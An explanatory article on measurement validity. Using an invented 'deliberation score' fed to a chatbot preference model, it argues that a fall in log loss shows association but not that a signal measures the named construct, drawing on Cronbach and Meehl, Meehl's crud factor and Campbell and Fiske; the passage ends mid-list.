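# Why added predictive power is weak evidence that a signal measures the intended construct

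## What is being claimed when a signal is said to measure something?

Researchers often want to measure attributes of people that nobody can observe directly, such as how anxious someone is, how far they trust their government, or how carefully they thought before answering a question. They record something they can observe, such as questionnaire answers or response times, and treat it as a measure of the attribute. When adding this quantity to a statistical model improves predictions of some outcome, they often cite the improvement as evidence that the quantity measures what its name suggests.

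Psychologists have disputed since the 1950s whether a signal that improves prediction can be assumed to measure the intended construct. The question has come up again in machine learning, where chatbot developers train models to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, and can give those models almost any data they have recorded about the person. Better prediction is some evidence that a signal measures the named attribute, but it is weak evidence because many other things would improve prediction in the same way.

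### Terms from psychological testing

A *construct* is the attribute that someone wants to measure. The word comes from psychological testing, where a standard guide is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association. Its chapter *Validity* includes mathematics achievement, depression and self-esteem among its examples of constructs. Physical fitness is a more everyday example. A running coach can't measure it directly and has to infer it from something else.

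The *signal* is the recorded quantity that people claim measures the construct. For the coach, it might be resting heart rate, taken from a watch. The *criterion* is the outcome she wants to predict and uses to judge the signal, such as each runner's time in a ten-kilometre race. The criterion also differs from the construct, since a fit runner can run slowly because of a cold.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. NCME's *Assessment Glossary* explains it using classical test theory, in which an observed score is the sum of a true score and an independent random error. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. If resting heart rates across a running club have a variance of 100, and 20 of that is noise from one morning to the next, the reliability is 0.8. "True" here means only the average over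 endless repetitions of the same test, so a watch that reads eight beats too high every morning can still be reliable.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the signal as a measure of the construct. The 2014 *Standards* drop the word "construct" and treat validity as a single concept. Their chapter *Validity* says that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself, and names two ways an interpretation can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the measure misses part of the attribute. Heart rate as a measure of fitness, for example, reveals little about muscular strength. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the attribute moves the scores. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the pulse without making anyone fitter, so a patient who takes them can look like an athlete in the watch's data.

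*Incremental validity* is the extent to which a measure improves the prediction of a criterion beyond what other sources of data allow (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003, *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*). For example, a coach who already knows each runner's age and weekly mileage would check whether adding heart rate improves her forecasts of race times. Lee Sechrest, the psychologist who proposed the concept in 1963, wanted this improvement in addition to evidence about what a test measures, not as a substitute for it.

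### How a preference model works

A preference model gives each answer a single numerical score. Developers train it on records of many comparisons. In each comparison, a *rater*, whom many papers call an annotator, reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one. If the developers then use the scores to train a chatbot, they call the model a reward model.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers, it reads:

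P(rater prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point gap in A's favour gives 0.73, and a three-point gap gives 0.95.

Developers use *log loss* both to train the model and to judge it. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss on one comparison as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, so that the model gives A a probability of 0.73. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every comparison. Developers average the loss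 over comparisons not used in training, and a lower average means better prediction.

The criterion throughout is the rater's recorded choice. The calculation does not depend on whether the chosen answer was correct or whether the rater would choose it again after an hour's thought.

### The deliberation score

In an invented example, a company logs how long each rater spends on each comparison and turns the time into a *deliberation score*, with longer times scoring higher. It gives the score to its preference model as a *conditioning variable*, an extra input that may affect the model's predictions and usually describes the rater or the situation.

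Adding the deliberation score to both answers' scores would have no effect, because it cancels when the model subtracts one from the other. The company could instead let the model learn a factor for each level of the deliberation score and multiply the gap between the answers' scores by that factor. If the factor for long times is 1.5, the gap in the comparison above grows from 1 to 1.5 and the predicted probability of A rises to 0.82. The loss falls from 0.31 to 0.20 if the rater picks A, but rises from 1.31 to 1.70 if the rater picks B. Over many comparisons, the larger factor lowers the average loss only if slow choices agree with the model's scores more often than quick ones.

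The company finds that the deliberation score lowers the average loss on unseen comparisons. It concludes that the score measures careful thought.

The conclusion has some basis. People who run surveys have long used response times to catch respondents who click through without reading, and *Careless responding detection revisited* (2024) cites several experiments in which these times separated careful from careless respondents very effectively. But that evidence is mostly about people who rush, and it gives much less reason to think that a rater who took ninety seconds thought harder than one who took sixty.

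Researchers who bring response times into preference learning have in fact read them quite differently. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. They tested the idea with simulated response times, and they warn that real ones are noisy and depend on the rater's usual speed and on the complexity of the task, which is why their method compares times only within similar groups, such as the comparisons of a single rater. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, likewise use time to gauge how strongly people prefer one option. They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence builds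 up and the shorter the response. If one ignores the times, the model's choice probabilities reduce to Bradley–Terry. On this account a long response often marks a near tie between the answers, and the rater who spent ninety seconds may have been close to tossing a coin. (As Echenique and colleagues note, standard preference datasets do not yet log response times, so a company would have to start collecting them.)

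Slow choices should be harder to predict if long times reflect near ties, but probably easier if they reflect care. A model that learns its own factors can exploit either pattern to reduce its loss, so the lower loss alone is not enough to tell which pattern produced it. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, criticised psychologists for a similar step, inferring from quick responses that certain choices were intuitive. In two example datasets, they found no evidence that either type of choice was systematically faster once they allowed for how strongly people preferred one option to the other.

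### From lower loss to careful thought

Set out in full, the company's reasoning goes like this:

1. A preference model that sees only the prompts and answers has a certain average loss on unseen comparisons.
2. The same model has a lower loss on the same comparisons once it also receives the deliberation score.
3. So the deliberation score carries information about raters' choices that the model did not already have.
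4. If the deliberation score measured careful thought, one would expect it to carry such information.
5. So the deliberation score measures careful thought.

The two loss figures are observations. If the company ran a fair comparison and the fall in loss is too large to be luck, it follows that the score carries new information. We can also grant that a measure of careful thought would probably help with prediction. But the conclusion that the score measures careful thought also depends on the premise that little else would have helped in the same way, and the company has offered no argument for that premise.

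The reasoning conflates three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that *the signal predicts*, meaning that choices follow a different pattern when the deliberation score is high than when it is low. For some purposes, prediction is enough. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as a block test predicts something of interest to the employer.

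A stronger claim is that *the signal carries new information*, known as incremental validity. A signal can be predictive without adding information. For example, the deliberation score partly reflects answer length, because long answers take longer to read, but a preference model can already get length from the text. The right kind of evidence for new information is a lower loss than that of a well-trained model without the score.

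The claim that a signal measures the named construct is a claim about why the signal predicts, and the size of the predictive gain does not settle it. *Validity* includes a parallel from hiring, where a strong relation between a test and job performance is ordinarily not enough even to justify using the test. One must also ask whether the performance measure is meaningful and whether the interpretation holds across groups of applicants. Economists now face the same problem with variables that AI models extract from text and images. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out that a measure of trust should not simply reproduce income or the quality of institutions, which are correlated with trust. They allow that an opaque model may do no harm when prediction is the only goal. Opacity matters when researchers want to interpret the resulting variable, and Dell and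 Rambachan argue that researchers must then check the variable against explicit criteria rather than rely on an informal argument that it is a reasonable proxy.

A signal can measure the intended construct without adding predictive power. If every rater in the company's pool were equally careful, a perfect measure of care would give them all the same score and would not improve any prediction.

The distinction matters in practice once the company relies on the score's name to make a decision. Suppose it gives slow raters more weight because it assumes they think harder. If the deliberation score mostly picks out people reading in their second language, the company has unknowingly changed whose preferences its chatbot learns.

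### Other ways to get the same gain

A *confound* is a third factor that affects both the signal and the criterion. For example, difficult prompts may slow raters down and also make their choices harder to predict, regardless of how carefully the raters think. *Leakage* occurs when the model receives information about the answer or the test data that it would not have in real use. This would happen if raters had to write an explanation whenever they disagreed with an older model and the clock kept running while they typed. The score may also be a *proxy*, which predicts because it stands in for something else, such as a rater's age group or even identity, since people tend to work at habitual speeds. Finally, the *criterion* may be flawed. If slow raters are the ones who keep checking the company's instructions, the score helps predict obedience to those instructions, which the company has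 recorded as preference.

These explanations can also hold together, and alongside some real effect of careful thought.

A deliberation score that was pure noise would not reliably lower the loss on unseen comparisons, so a solid gain makes it very unlikely that the score is only noise. If the company's raters differ in care, and care makes their choices easier to predict, then a good measure of care should have produced a gain, and the lack of one would have counted against the company's reading. But difficult prompts, a badly placed clock, habitual speed and obedience to instructions could each have produced a gain too, so the lower loss is little reason to favour careful thought over any of them.

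## What does a fall in prediction loss show?

Information theory shows that, at least for a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs, the fall in log loss from adding a signal measures exactly how strongly the signal and the criterion are associated, but not why they are associated.

### The gain as mutual information

Let X stand for everything the preference model already receives, here the prompt and the two answers. Let Z be the deliberation score and Y the rater's choice. Suppose that in some situation a rater picks answer A with true probability p, while the model gives A a probability of q. The model's expected log loss is then:

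−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = p. An *ideal predictor* always gives the true probability for its inputs. It still has some loss, because knowing that a choice is a 70–30 matter doesn't reveal which way it will fall. The loss that remains is the *entropy* of the choice:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy runs from 0 for a certain choice to 0.693 for a coin toss. Its average over all the situations that X can describe, written H(Y|X), is the ideal predictor's loss without the deliberation score. With the score, the loss is H(Y|X,Z). Information theorists call the difference the *conditional mutual information* between Y and Z given X:

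I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z makes no difference to the choice probabilities once X is fixed. It is also symmetric, meaning that response times help to predict choices exactly as much as choices help to predict response times. It therefore can't be used to tell whether care shaped the choice, the choice lengthened the response time, or something else affected both.

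*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) examines which loss functions sensibly measure how much extra data helps prediction. It requires that the measured benefit never increase when the outcome is recoded without discarding anything relevant to the extra data. With three or more possible outcomes, only log loss meets this requirement, and the benefit is then the mutual information up to a constant multiple. A rater's choice has only two outcomes, so other losses, such as squared error, also meet it. The company could therefore use another loss and get a different number for the same gain, but it would face the same problem of interpretation.

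An ideal predictor gains exactly as much from any one-to-one relabelling of the signal as from the signal itself. The company could take the logarithm of the times, replace each distinct time with its own arbitrary code word, or reverse the scale and call the result a haste score. Every version sorts the comparisons into the same groups. *Conditional probing* (2021), which proposes a way to measure what a representation adds to a baseline, notes that one-to-one recodings are equally useful to a predictor that may use any function.

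Real models can compute only some functions of their input. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) shows that computation can create usable information for such limited predictors, which is impossible in standard information theory. For example, a preference model that handles long texts badly might gain from response times because they serve as a rough word count, even though the exact word count was already in its input. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from this. So the company can't infer that the score carries information missing from the model's input, because the score may only supply information the model had failed to extract.

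### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that in every comparison one answer is more accurate, and that it can be identified from the text. Half the raters are slow (Z = 1) and half are quick (Z = 0). Slow raters prefer the more accurate answer 70% of the time, and quick raters prefer it 50% of the time.

Without the deliberation score, an ideal predictor gives the more accurate answer a probability of 0.6, and its average loss is H(0.6), or 0.673. With the score, its loss is H(0.7) = 0.611 for slow raters and H(0.5) = 0.693 for quick ones, an average of 0.652. The gain is 0.021 *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. (Measured as squared error, the loss falls from 0.24 to 0.23.)

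In World A, the deliberation score measures careful thought correctly 75% of the time. Careful raters choose the accurate answer 80% of the time and careless raters 40% of the time, whatever their speed. Of 100 slow raters, 75 are careful and 25 careless, so 60 + 10 = 70 choose the accurate answer. Of 100 quick raters, 25 are careful and 75 careless, so 20 + 30 = 50 choose it.

In World B, the same numbers apply to age group. Three quarters of the slow raters and a quarter of the quick raters are over forty. Raters over forty choose the accurate answer 80% of the time, and younger raters choose it 40% of the time. Careful thought is equally common among slow and quick raters. Again, 70% of slow raters and 50% of quick raters choose the accurate answer.

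The joint distribution of Y and Z is identical in the two worlds, so any statistic the company computes from it is too. Another million comparisons would only make the estimates of 0.7 and 0.5 more precise in both. In World A, a perfect record of careful thought would lower the loss to 0.587, so the deliberation score achieves about a quarter of the reduction that such a record would. The same is true of age in World B. The company needs evidence from outside these data to tell the worlds apart, such as the raters' ages or an experiment that changes how carefully they think.

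### What a preference model can learn from a fact about the rater

The Bradley–Terry model restricts where a gain can come from, since anything added equally to both answers' scores cancels. That holds for any function h(Z) of the deliberation score:

σ([r(A) + h(Z)] − [r(B) + h(Z)]) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the proof for any term shared by all answers to a prompt, covering both pairs and rankings of several answers. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes the same limitation from the rater's side. Two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. If careful thought made raters harsher on all answers by the same amount, their pairwise choices would not change.

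The limitation extends beyond the Bradley–Terry model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that shifting all the scores also leaves the predictions unchanged in a model that gives each answer a normal distribution of scores instead of a single number. To remedy this, the paper collects extra labels that record whether each answer, judged alone, exceeds two fixed standards of quality.

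With pairwise choices alone, any gain has to come from an *interaction*, a term in which the deliberation score combines with something that differs between the two answers. If f is a feature of an answer and w a weight that the model learns, one can add Z × w × f to each answer's score. The gap between the answers then changes by:

Z × w × (f(A) − f(B))

In the worked example, let f be 1 for the more accurate answer and 0 for the other. The model reproduces the choices if w is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and it otherwise scores the two answers equally. In that model, slow raters favour accuracy and quick raters are indifferent to it.

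But suppose the more accurate answer was also the longer one in every comparison. A model with f as an indicator of the longer answer would make the same predictions and so have the same loss. The fall in loss would then fit both the claim that slow raters care about accuracy and the claim that they like long answers. People who like long answers might take longer because they read to the end. Comparisons in which the more accurate answer is shorter would help separate these possibilities, but only if the company had enough of them and checked them.

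Features of the display can also interact with the score. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) lists attention, time constraints and the order of presentation among the things that may affect a judge's choice. If hurried raters tend to click whichever answer appears first, a term that combines speed with position will lower the loss. The lower loss would have something to do with carelessness, but it would be poor evidence that slow raters were thinking carefully about the content.

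### How far a gain should move belief

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a finding should change the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose that signals that measure careful thought lower the loss 90% of the time, and signals that measure something else lower it 60% of the time. The *likelihood ratio* is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who gave the company's reading a probability of 0.20 before seeing the result had odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 0.27.

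The company's gain is statistically significant, but that does not make it much stronger evidence of careful thought. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same formula to significance tests, where the likelihood ratio is the chance of detecting a real effect divided by the false-positive rate. A test that detects 80% of real effects and has a 5% false-positive rate has a ratio of 16, enough to raise a probability of 0.20 to 0.80. But the 5% is the chance of a positive result from a signal unrelated to the choices. The company needs the chance of a gain from a signal that is related to the choices for some reason other than careful thought, and that chance is far higher.

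More data from the same process won't help. Pollanen proves that the effective false-positive rate approaches 100% as a study grows if an unmeasured confound persists and pushes the result in the direction under test. The likelihood ratio then approaches 1, so a positive result barely changes the prior belief. In the company's case, a larger test set would make smaller gains detectable, which would raise both the 90% and the 60% towards 100%.

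Repeating the result on more datasets doesn't help much either. The gains are not independent evidence if the company keeps using the same kind of raters and the same clock, because whatever produced the first gain will probably produce the others. If they were independent, eleven gains, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 0.20 to above 0.95.

The evidence is even weaker if the company tries several versions of a signal, such as total time, time per word and time relative to the rater's average, and reports whichever works best. If the three were independent, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time for true measures and 93.6% of the time for false ones, so success would be only 1.07 times as likely for a true measure. Three versions of one response time are not independent, so the evidence would weaken less than this.

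### The crud factor

The 60% in this calculation is invented, but there is good reason to expect a high figure. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), the psychologist Paul Meehl used the name *crud factor* for the tendency of everything in the social sciences to correlate to some extent with everything else. People's traits have many causes in their genes and life histories, and these causes correlate with one another. The resulting correlations are real, so a larger sample makes them easier to detect.

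Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had looked for such correlations in a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors completed in 1966. They cross-tabulated fifteen variables, including father's occupation, birth order, religious preference and attitude to school. All 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relation. When they split leisure activities and school clubs into separate yes-or-no variables, 92% of the 990 pairs were significantly related. Some relations could easily be explained in several ways, and others were baffling.

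Meehl also imagined psychologists who draw a theory from one pot and a pair of variables from another, then pretend the theory predicts a positive correlation between the two variables. If the true correlation averages 0.30 and each study compares two groups of 37 people, which he took to be typical, the worthless theory gets a significant result in its favour about one time in three. With an average correlation of 0.40, the figure is 43%. A company that gives its model a fact about raters is in much the same position as these psychologists, and preference datasets can include far more than 74 people.

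Meehl argued, against a common view, that background correlations can be large enough to mislead even people who look at the size of an effect. He pointed to correlations of around 0.35 to 0.40 between the clinical scales of a standard personality inventory. Those scales share a questionnaire format, which probably inflates the figure. But a weaker background correlation could still produce the gain in the worked example, where the correlation between the deliberation score and choosing the accurate answer is only about 0.20.

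A signal can be reliable and correlate with its construct, yet still consist mostly of something else. Meehl gives the example of an introversion scale with a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.40 with introversion. Introversion accounts for 16% of the variation in scores (0.40 squared), and random error accounts for 20%. The remaining 64%, which is four fifths of the reliable variation, reflects something other than introversion. (Meehl's own figure is three quarters, because he squares the reliability too.) When such a scale predicts an outcome, its predictive power may well come from that larger part.

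In *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), Orben and Lakens reviewed how psychologists use the crud factor and found that they often invoke it to discount small but significant effects. They warn that it has become a convenient way to dismiss unwanted results. Some researchers also describe it inaccurately. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* presents it as the idea that correlations between 0 and 0.20 are nothing but noise, although it cites Orben and Lakens's critique. Orben and Lakens define crud as real correlations that arise because causal structures connect all the variables, a definition quoted in *The regression trap*. Calling the company's gain crud therefore would not explain it, and would itself be a claim about how large the background correlations are among these raters.

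*The Crud Factor*, an interactive explainer, recommends testing an association against the background spread of associations typical of the field instead of against zero. Suppose that background correlations have a standard deviation of 0.10. Beyond about a hundred observations, collecting more data mostly measures the background more precisely. If a true effect had a correlation of 0.20, even the best rule for distinguishing it from the background by correlation alone would be wrong about 16% of the time, however large the sample. *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (2025) likewise scores an association by how extreme it is relative to estimates of confounding bias, rather than by its size alone.

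The company could similarly give its model other facts from its logs, such as each rater's screen size or usual starting hour. If most of them produced gains of around 0.02 nats, the deliberation score's gain of 0.021 would be unremarkable. If almost none did, the score's gain would be unusual, but in World B age would be the reason.

### Suppressor variables and redundant measures

A signal can lower the loss even when it has no relation to the criterion on its own. A *suppressor variable*, for example, improves prediction by removing noise from another input.

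Suppose the company also gives its model the result of a two-item questionnaire about whether raters value accuracy. Half of them do, and they choose the accurate answer at a rate of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the rest. All the raters who value accuracy tick the first item, and no others do. The second item is badly worded, and it is ticked by all the raters reading in a second language and no others. They make up half of each group. The company keeps only the total number of items ticked, so a total of 1 may come from a rater who values accuracy or from one who misread the second item.

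With the questionnaire alone, an ideal predictor's loss is 0.630. Suppose the slow raters are exactly the second-language readers. The deliberation score is then useless on its own, because second-language readers choose just as the others do, and the loss without the questionnaire stays at 0.673. But combined with the questionnaire, the score resolves every ambiguous total, and the loss falls to 0.587. This gain of 0.043 nats is twice the gain in World A, but it comes from a signal that measures which language people read most easily. The company could easily mistake this large improvement for a sign that careful thought matters a great deal.

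Conversely, a valid measure may add no predictive power. Suppose that in World A the model already receives a perfect record of which raters think carefully. Its loss is then 0.587 with or without the deliberation score, because speed has no further connection with choice once careful thought is accounted for. The score still matches careful thought 75% of the time. If the record contained errors, the score could improve prediction again, which is why measurement error in the control variables matters in disputes about incremental validity.

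True measures can be redundant, which makes a failure to improve prediction harder to interpret. On the earlier figures, true measures give no gain 10% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, so finding no gain would lower the probability of the company's reading from 0.20 to 0.06. This would change the odds more than finding a gain would. But the 10% figure assumes that few true measures are redundant. If 40% of them gave no gain, as with false ones, neither result would be evidence on the question.

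### When a gain is strong evidence

The likelihood ratio is high when the finding would be surprising if the signal did not measure the construct. The prediction that the loss will fall is too easily met to give a high ratio. Meehl observed that better data make a test harder to pass in physics, where a theory predicts a number, but easier to pass in much of psychology, where a theory predicts only that two things will be related. In an earlier paper, *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, he had recommended testing theories against numerical values, even approximate ones.

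The company could make a numerical prediction if it first studied careful thought by another method, with separate raters. Suppose it found that the deliberation score matched careful thought 75% of the time, and that careful and careless raters preferred accurate answers at rates of 0.8 and 0.4. Before opening its preference data, it could predict rates of 0.7 and 0.5 for slow and quick raters and a gain of about 0.021 nats. If the data matched these predictions, age could still be the real explanation, but it would have to produce the same figures by coincidence. Worlds A and B match only because the example was designed that way.

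A predicted pattern can serve a similar purpose when numerical predictions aren't possible. If the score measures careful thought, it should improve predictions most where one answer contains an error that takes effort to find, and hardly at all where the answers differ only in tone. Suppose this pattern would appear half the time if the company were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and a prior probability of 0.20 that the company is right would rise to 0.71. Even if the company is right, the pattern is less likely to appear than a gain alone, but it is much stronger evidence if it does.

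Those figures depend on which rival explanations are being considered. Second-language readers might be slow and might also judge tone differently. In that case the gain should also appear on tone, so the prediction distinguishes this explanation from careful thought. A prediction that the score will help most on difficult prompts would be much less useful, because prompt difficulty is itself a rival explanation. The company would also have to write down its prediction before looking at the results, since some subset of comparisons in a large dataset will almost always show a pattern consistent with careful thought.

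## Why did psychologists stop treating prediction as proof of meaning?

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly judged a test by its correlation with an outcome they cared about, such as college grades or a psychiatrist's diagnosis. On this view a test had a separate validity for each criterion, and there was nothing more to ask about what it measured. Cronbach and Meehl cite a strict version from the psychologist Anne Anastasi. She wrote in 1950 that one can validate a test objectively only against a specific criterion, and that to call it a measure of anything more is "pure speculation". (They add that elsewhere in the same article she was willing to interpret tests through their relations with many kinds of behaviour, none of which had the special status of a criterion.)

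Under the strict view, the company could have reported that its deliberation score predicts raters' choices, but could not have called it a measure of careful thought. The company relies on the kind of evidence accepted under the older view of validity to draw a conclusion that only the newer view allows.

### The trouble with relying on a criterion

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) began as a test of the older kind. Its developers chose items because psychiatric patients answered them differently from people without a diagnosis. They based one scale, Pd ("psychopathic deviate"), on hospital patients whom doctors had diagnosed as asocial and amoral.

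Other researchers then found high Pd scores in groups that had little to do with hospitals. Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. Professional actors also scored high, as did high school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible. Supervisors tended to describe high-scoring nurses as "not shy". It would be absurd to define the scale as a measure of shooting accidents, and Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to name a type of behaviour that covers both careless hunters and Broadway actors. Yet they think any clinician familiar with the MMPI could have guessed these results from a rough idea of what high scorers are like. Such guesses are easy in hindsight, but they report that experts asked to predict the hunters' results did name Pd, another scale called Ma, or both. No one could have predicted how a new group would score from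 a list of past correlations.

Many attributes that interested clinicians had no good criterion to check a test against. L. L. Thurstone, who worked on intelligence tests, called the correlation between test and criterion obsolete for this reason. To validate a test of some narrow spatial ability, one would need judges to rate people on that ability, and their ratings would ordinarily be worthless. Construct validity came out of an APA committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Meehl and R. C. Challman first formulated the idea while considering how the proposed rules would apply to projective tests, such as those that ask people what they see in inkblots.

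Even when a criterion was available, it could be as doubtful as the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist found one patient easy-going but rated him as rigid, partly because he had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If the test and the ratings agree, they probably have something in common, but the ratings are no better than the test as evidence of what it is. The same problem arises when the criterion is a rater's choice between two answers.

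### Ruling out another interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl explain their alternative with an invented test, X. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. To report this as a prediction, a researcher only needs to describe the students and the procedure. But if the researcher cites the correlation as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, it makes sense to ask what else could explain it. X might instead measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students would also take a failed exam badly.

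One could separate the two readings by threatening the students' finances instead of their grades, because the aspiration reading implies a different result in that case. Cronbach and Meehl then add findings from further imaginary studies. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing questionnaire, the Taylor Anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest on average, followed by patients with reactive depression, people with no diagnosis and, last, patients diagnosed as psychopathic. These results all fit anxiety, and it is hard to see why ambition would make people think worse during electric shocks.

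The null results are more direct evidence against the idea that X measures academic aspiration. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or value orientation, though one would expect a measure of academic aspiration to correlate with all three. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that it is fairly safe to reject this interpretation.

Some of these findings are more useful than others. Cronbach and Meehl also include a correlation of 0.60 between sweating at the threat of failing psychology and sweating at the threat of failing mathematics. That makes the response unlikely to be peculiar to one course, but ambitious students would show the same pattern. The null results are informative only if the students differ enough in class and career plans for a correlation to appear. If X is a questionnaire, some of its high correlation with the Taylor scale may come from the shared format.

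### Nomological networks

The findings about X bear on anxiety only because psychologists already have some theory of anxiety, for example that threats raise it and that it interferes with thinking. Cronbach and Meehl call such a system of laws a *nomological network*. The laws may be statistical, and they may link constructs to one another, constructs to observable quantities, or observable quantities to one another, but at least some must involve observable quantities. On this account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. Since psychologists know only some of the laws involving anxiety, they do not yet know precisely what anxiety is.

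Anyone who claims a test measures a construct has to set out the network clearly enough for others to reject it. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network.

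Varied successful predictions support an interpretation of a test more strongly than similar ones do, because it is harder to find another explanation for them all. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the study design may be at fault. Researchers may revise the theory to save the test, but they must then check the revised theory against new data, because otherwise they could adjust it to fit almost any result.

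So far, the company's network contains only the prediction that care makes choices easier to predict. A fuller network would also include what makes people take care, what else they do when they are careful, and what is unrelated to care.

A network can also imply that a correlation should be modest. Psychologists initially selected items for children's intelligence tests partly because older children did better on them. But Cronbach and Meehl warn that an item that correlates 0.95 with age among elementary school pupils would be suspect. Children of the same age differ in intelligence, and only about 10% of the item's variation (1 − 0.95²) could reflect those differences. Similarly, careful raters should take longer over long answers, but a deliberation score that correlated 0.95 with word count would mostly measure length.

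Many studies had measured "empathy" by asking judges to observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis which found that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how he perceives anybody. A judge could therefore predict the answers accurately without any skill at reading that particular person.

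Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of a test's variation comes from the construct, not simply to declare the test valid. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, the relevant share seems to lie between 36% (0.60²) and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the laboratory problem might share something other than creativity. Neither limit can be estimated from the fall in the company's loss, since any part of the deliberation score could have caused it.

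### How a measure can outrank its criterion

People first judged temperature by touch. A column of mercury does not look like a measure of warmth, and people first took it seriously because it agreed with touch. Today nobody would correct a thermometer by feeling the water. Cronbach and Meehl call replacing the original standard in this way lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, and consider it legitimate.

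They give a similar account of the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children. Psychologists first valued it because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists who found no error in the testing would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's work.

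Raters' choices are a fallible guide to what people value, so the company might likewise hope that its deliberation score will turn out to be a better one. But the thermometer needed much more evidence than its agreement with touch. Different observers got the same reading from it, samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the mercury. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why heat makes mercury expand. So far, the only evidence for the deliberation score is that it agrees with the raters' choices.

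### Measuring several traits by several methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) addressed the problem of shared format by treating every test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it. *Method variance*, the variation in scores that comes from the method, can be large. In one experiment on rats, activity-wheel measures of hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 with each other, about as highly as each correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92), so the measures barely distinguished the two drives.

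With a single method, a researcher can't tell how much of a correlation comes from the trait and how much from the method. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations. They looked for *convergent* evidence, meaning agreement between different measures of the same trait, and *discriminant* evidence, meaning low agreement between measures of different traits. One of their small examples comes from a study of 166 people by G. D. Mayo, who compared peers' ratings of intelligence and effort with objective measures of both:

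| | Intelligence, peers | Effort, peers | Intelligence, objective | Effort, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, peers | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort, peers | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence, objective | **0.46** | 0.29 | – | |
| Effort, objective | **0.46*** | **0.40** | 0.10 | – |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The two plain bold figures are correlations between different measures of the same trait. They should be higher than the bold figure with an asterisk, which is the correlation between measures that differ in both trait and method.

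Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

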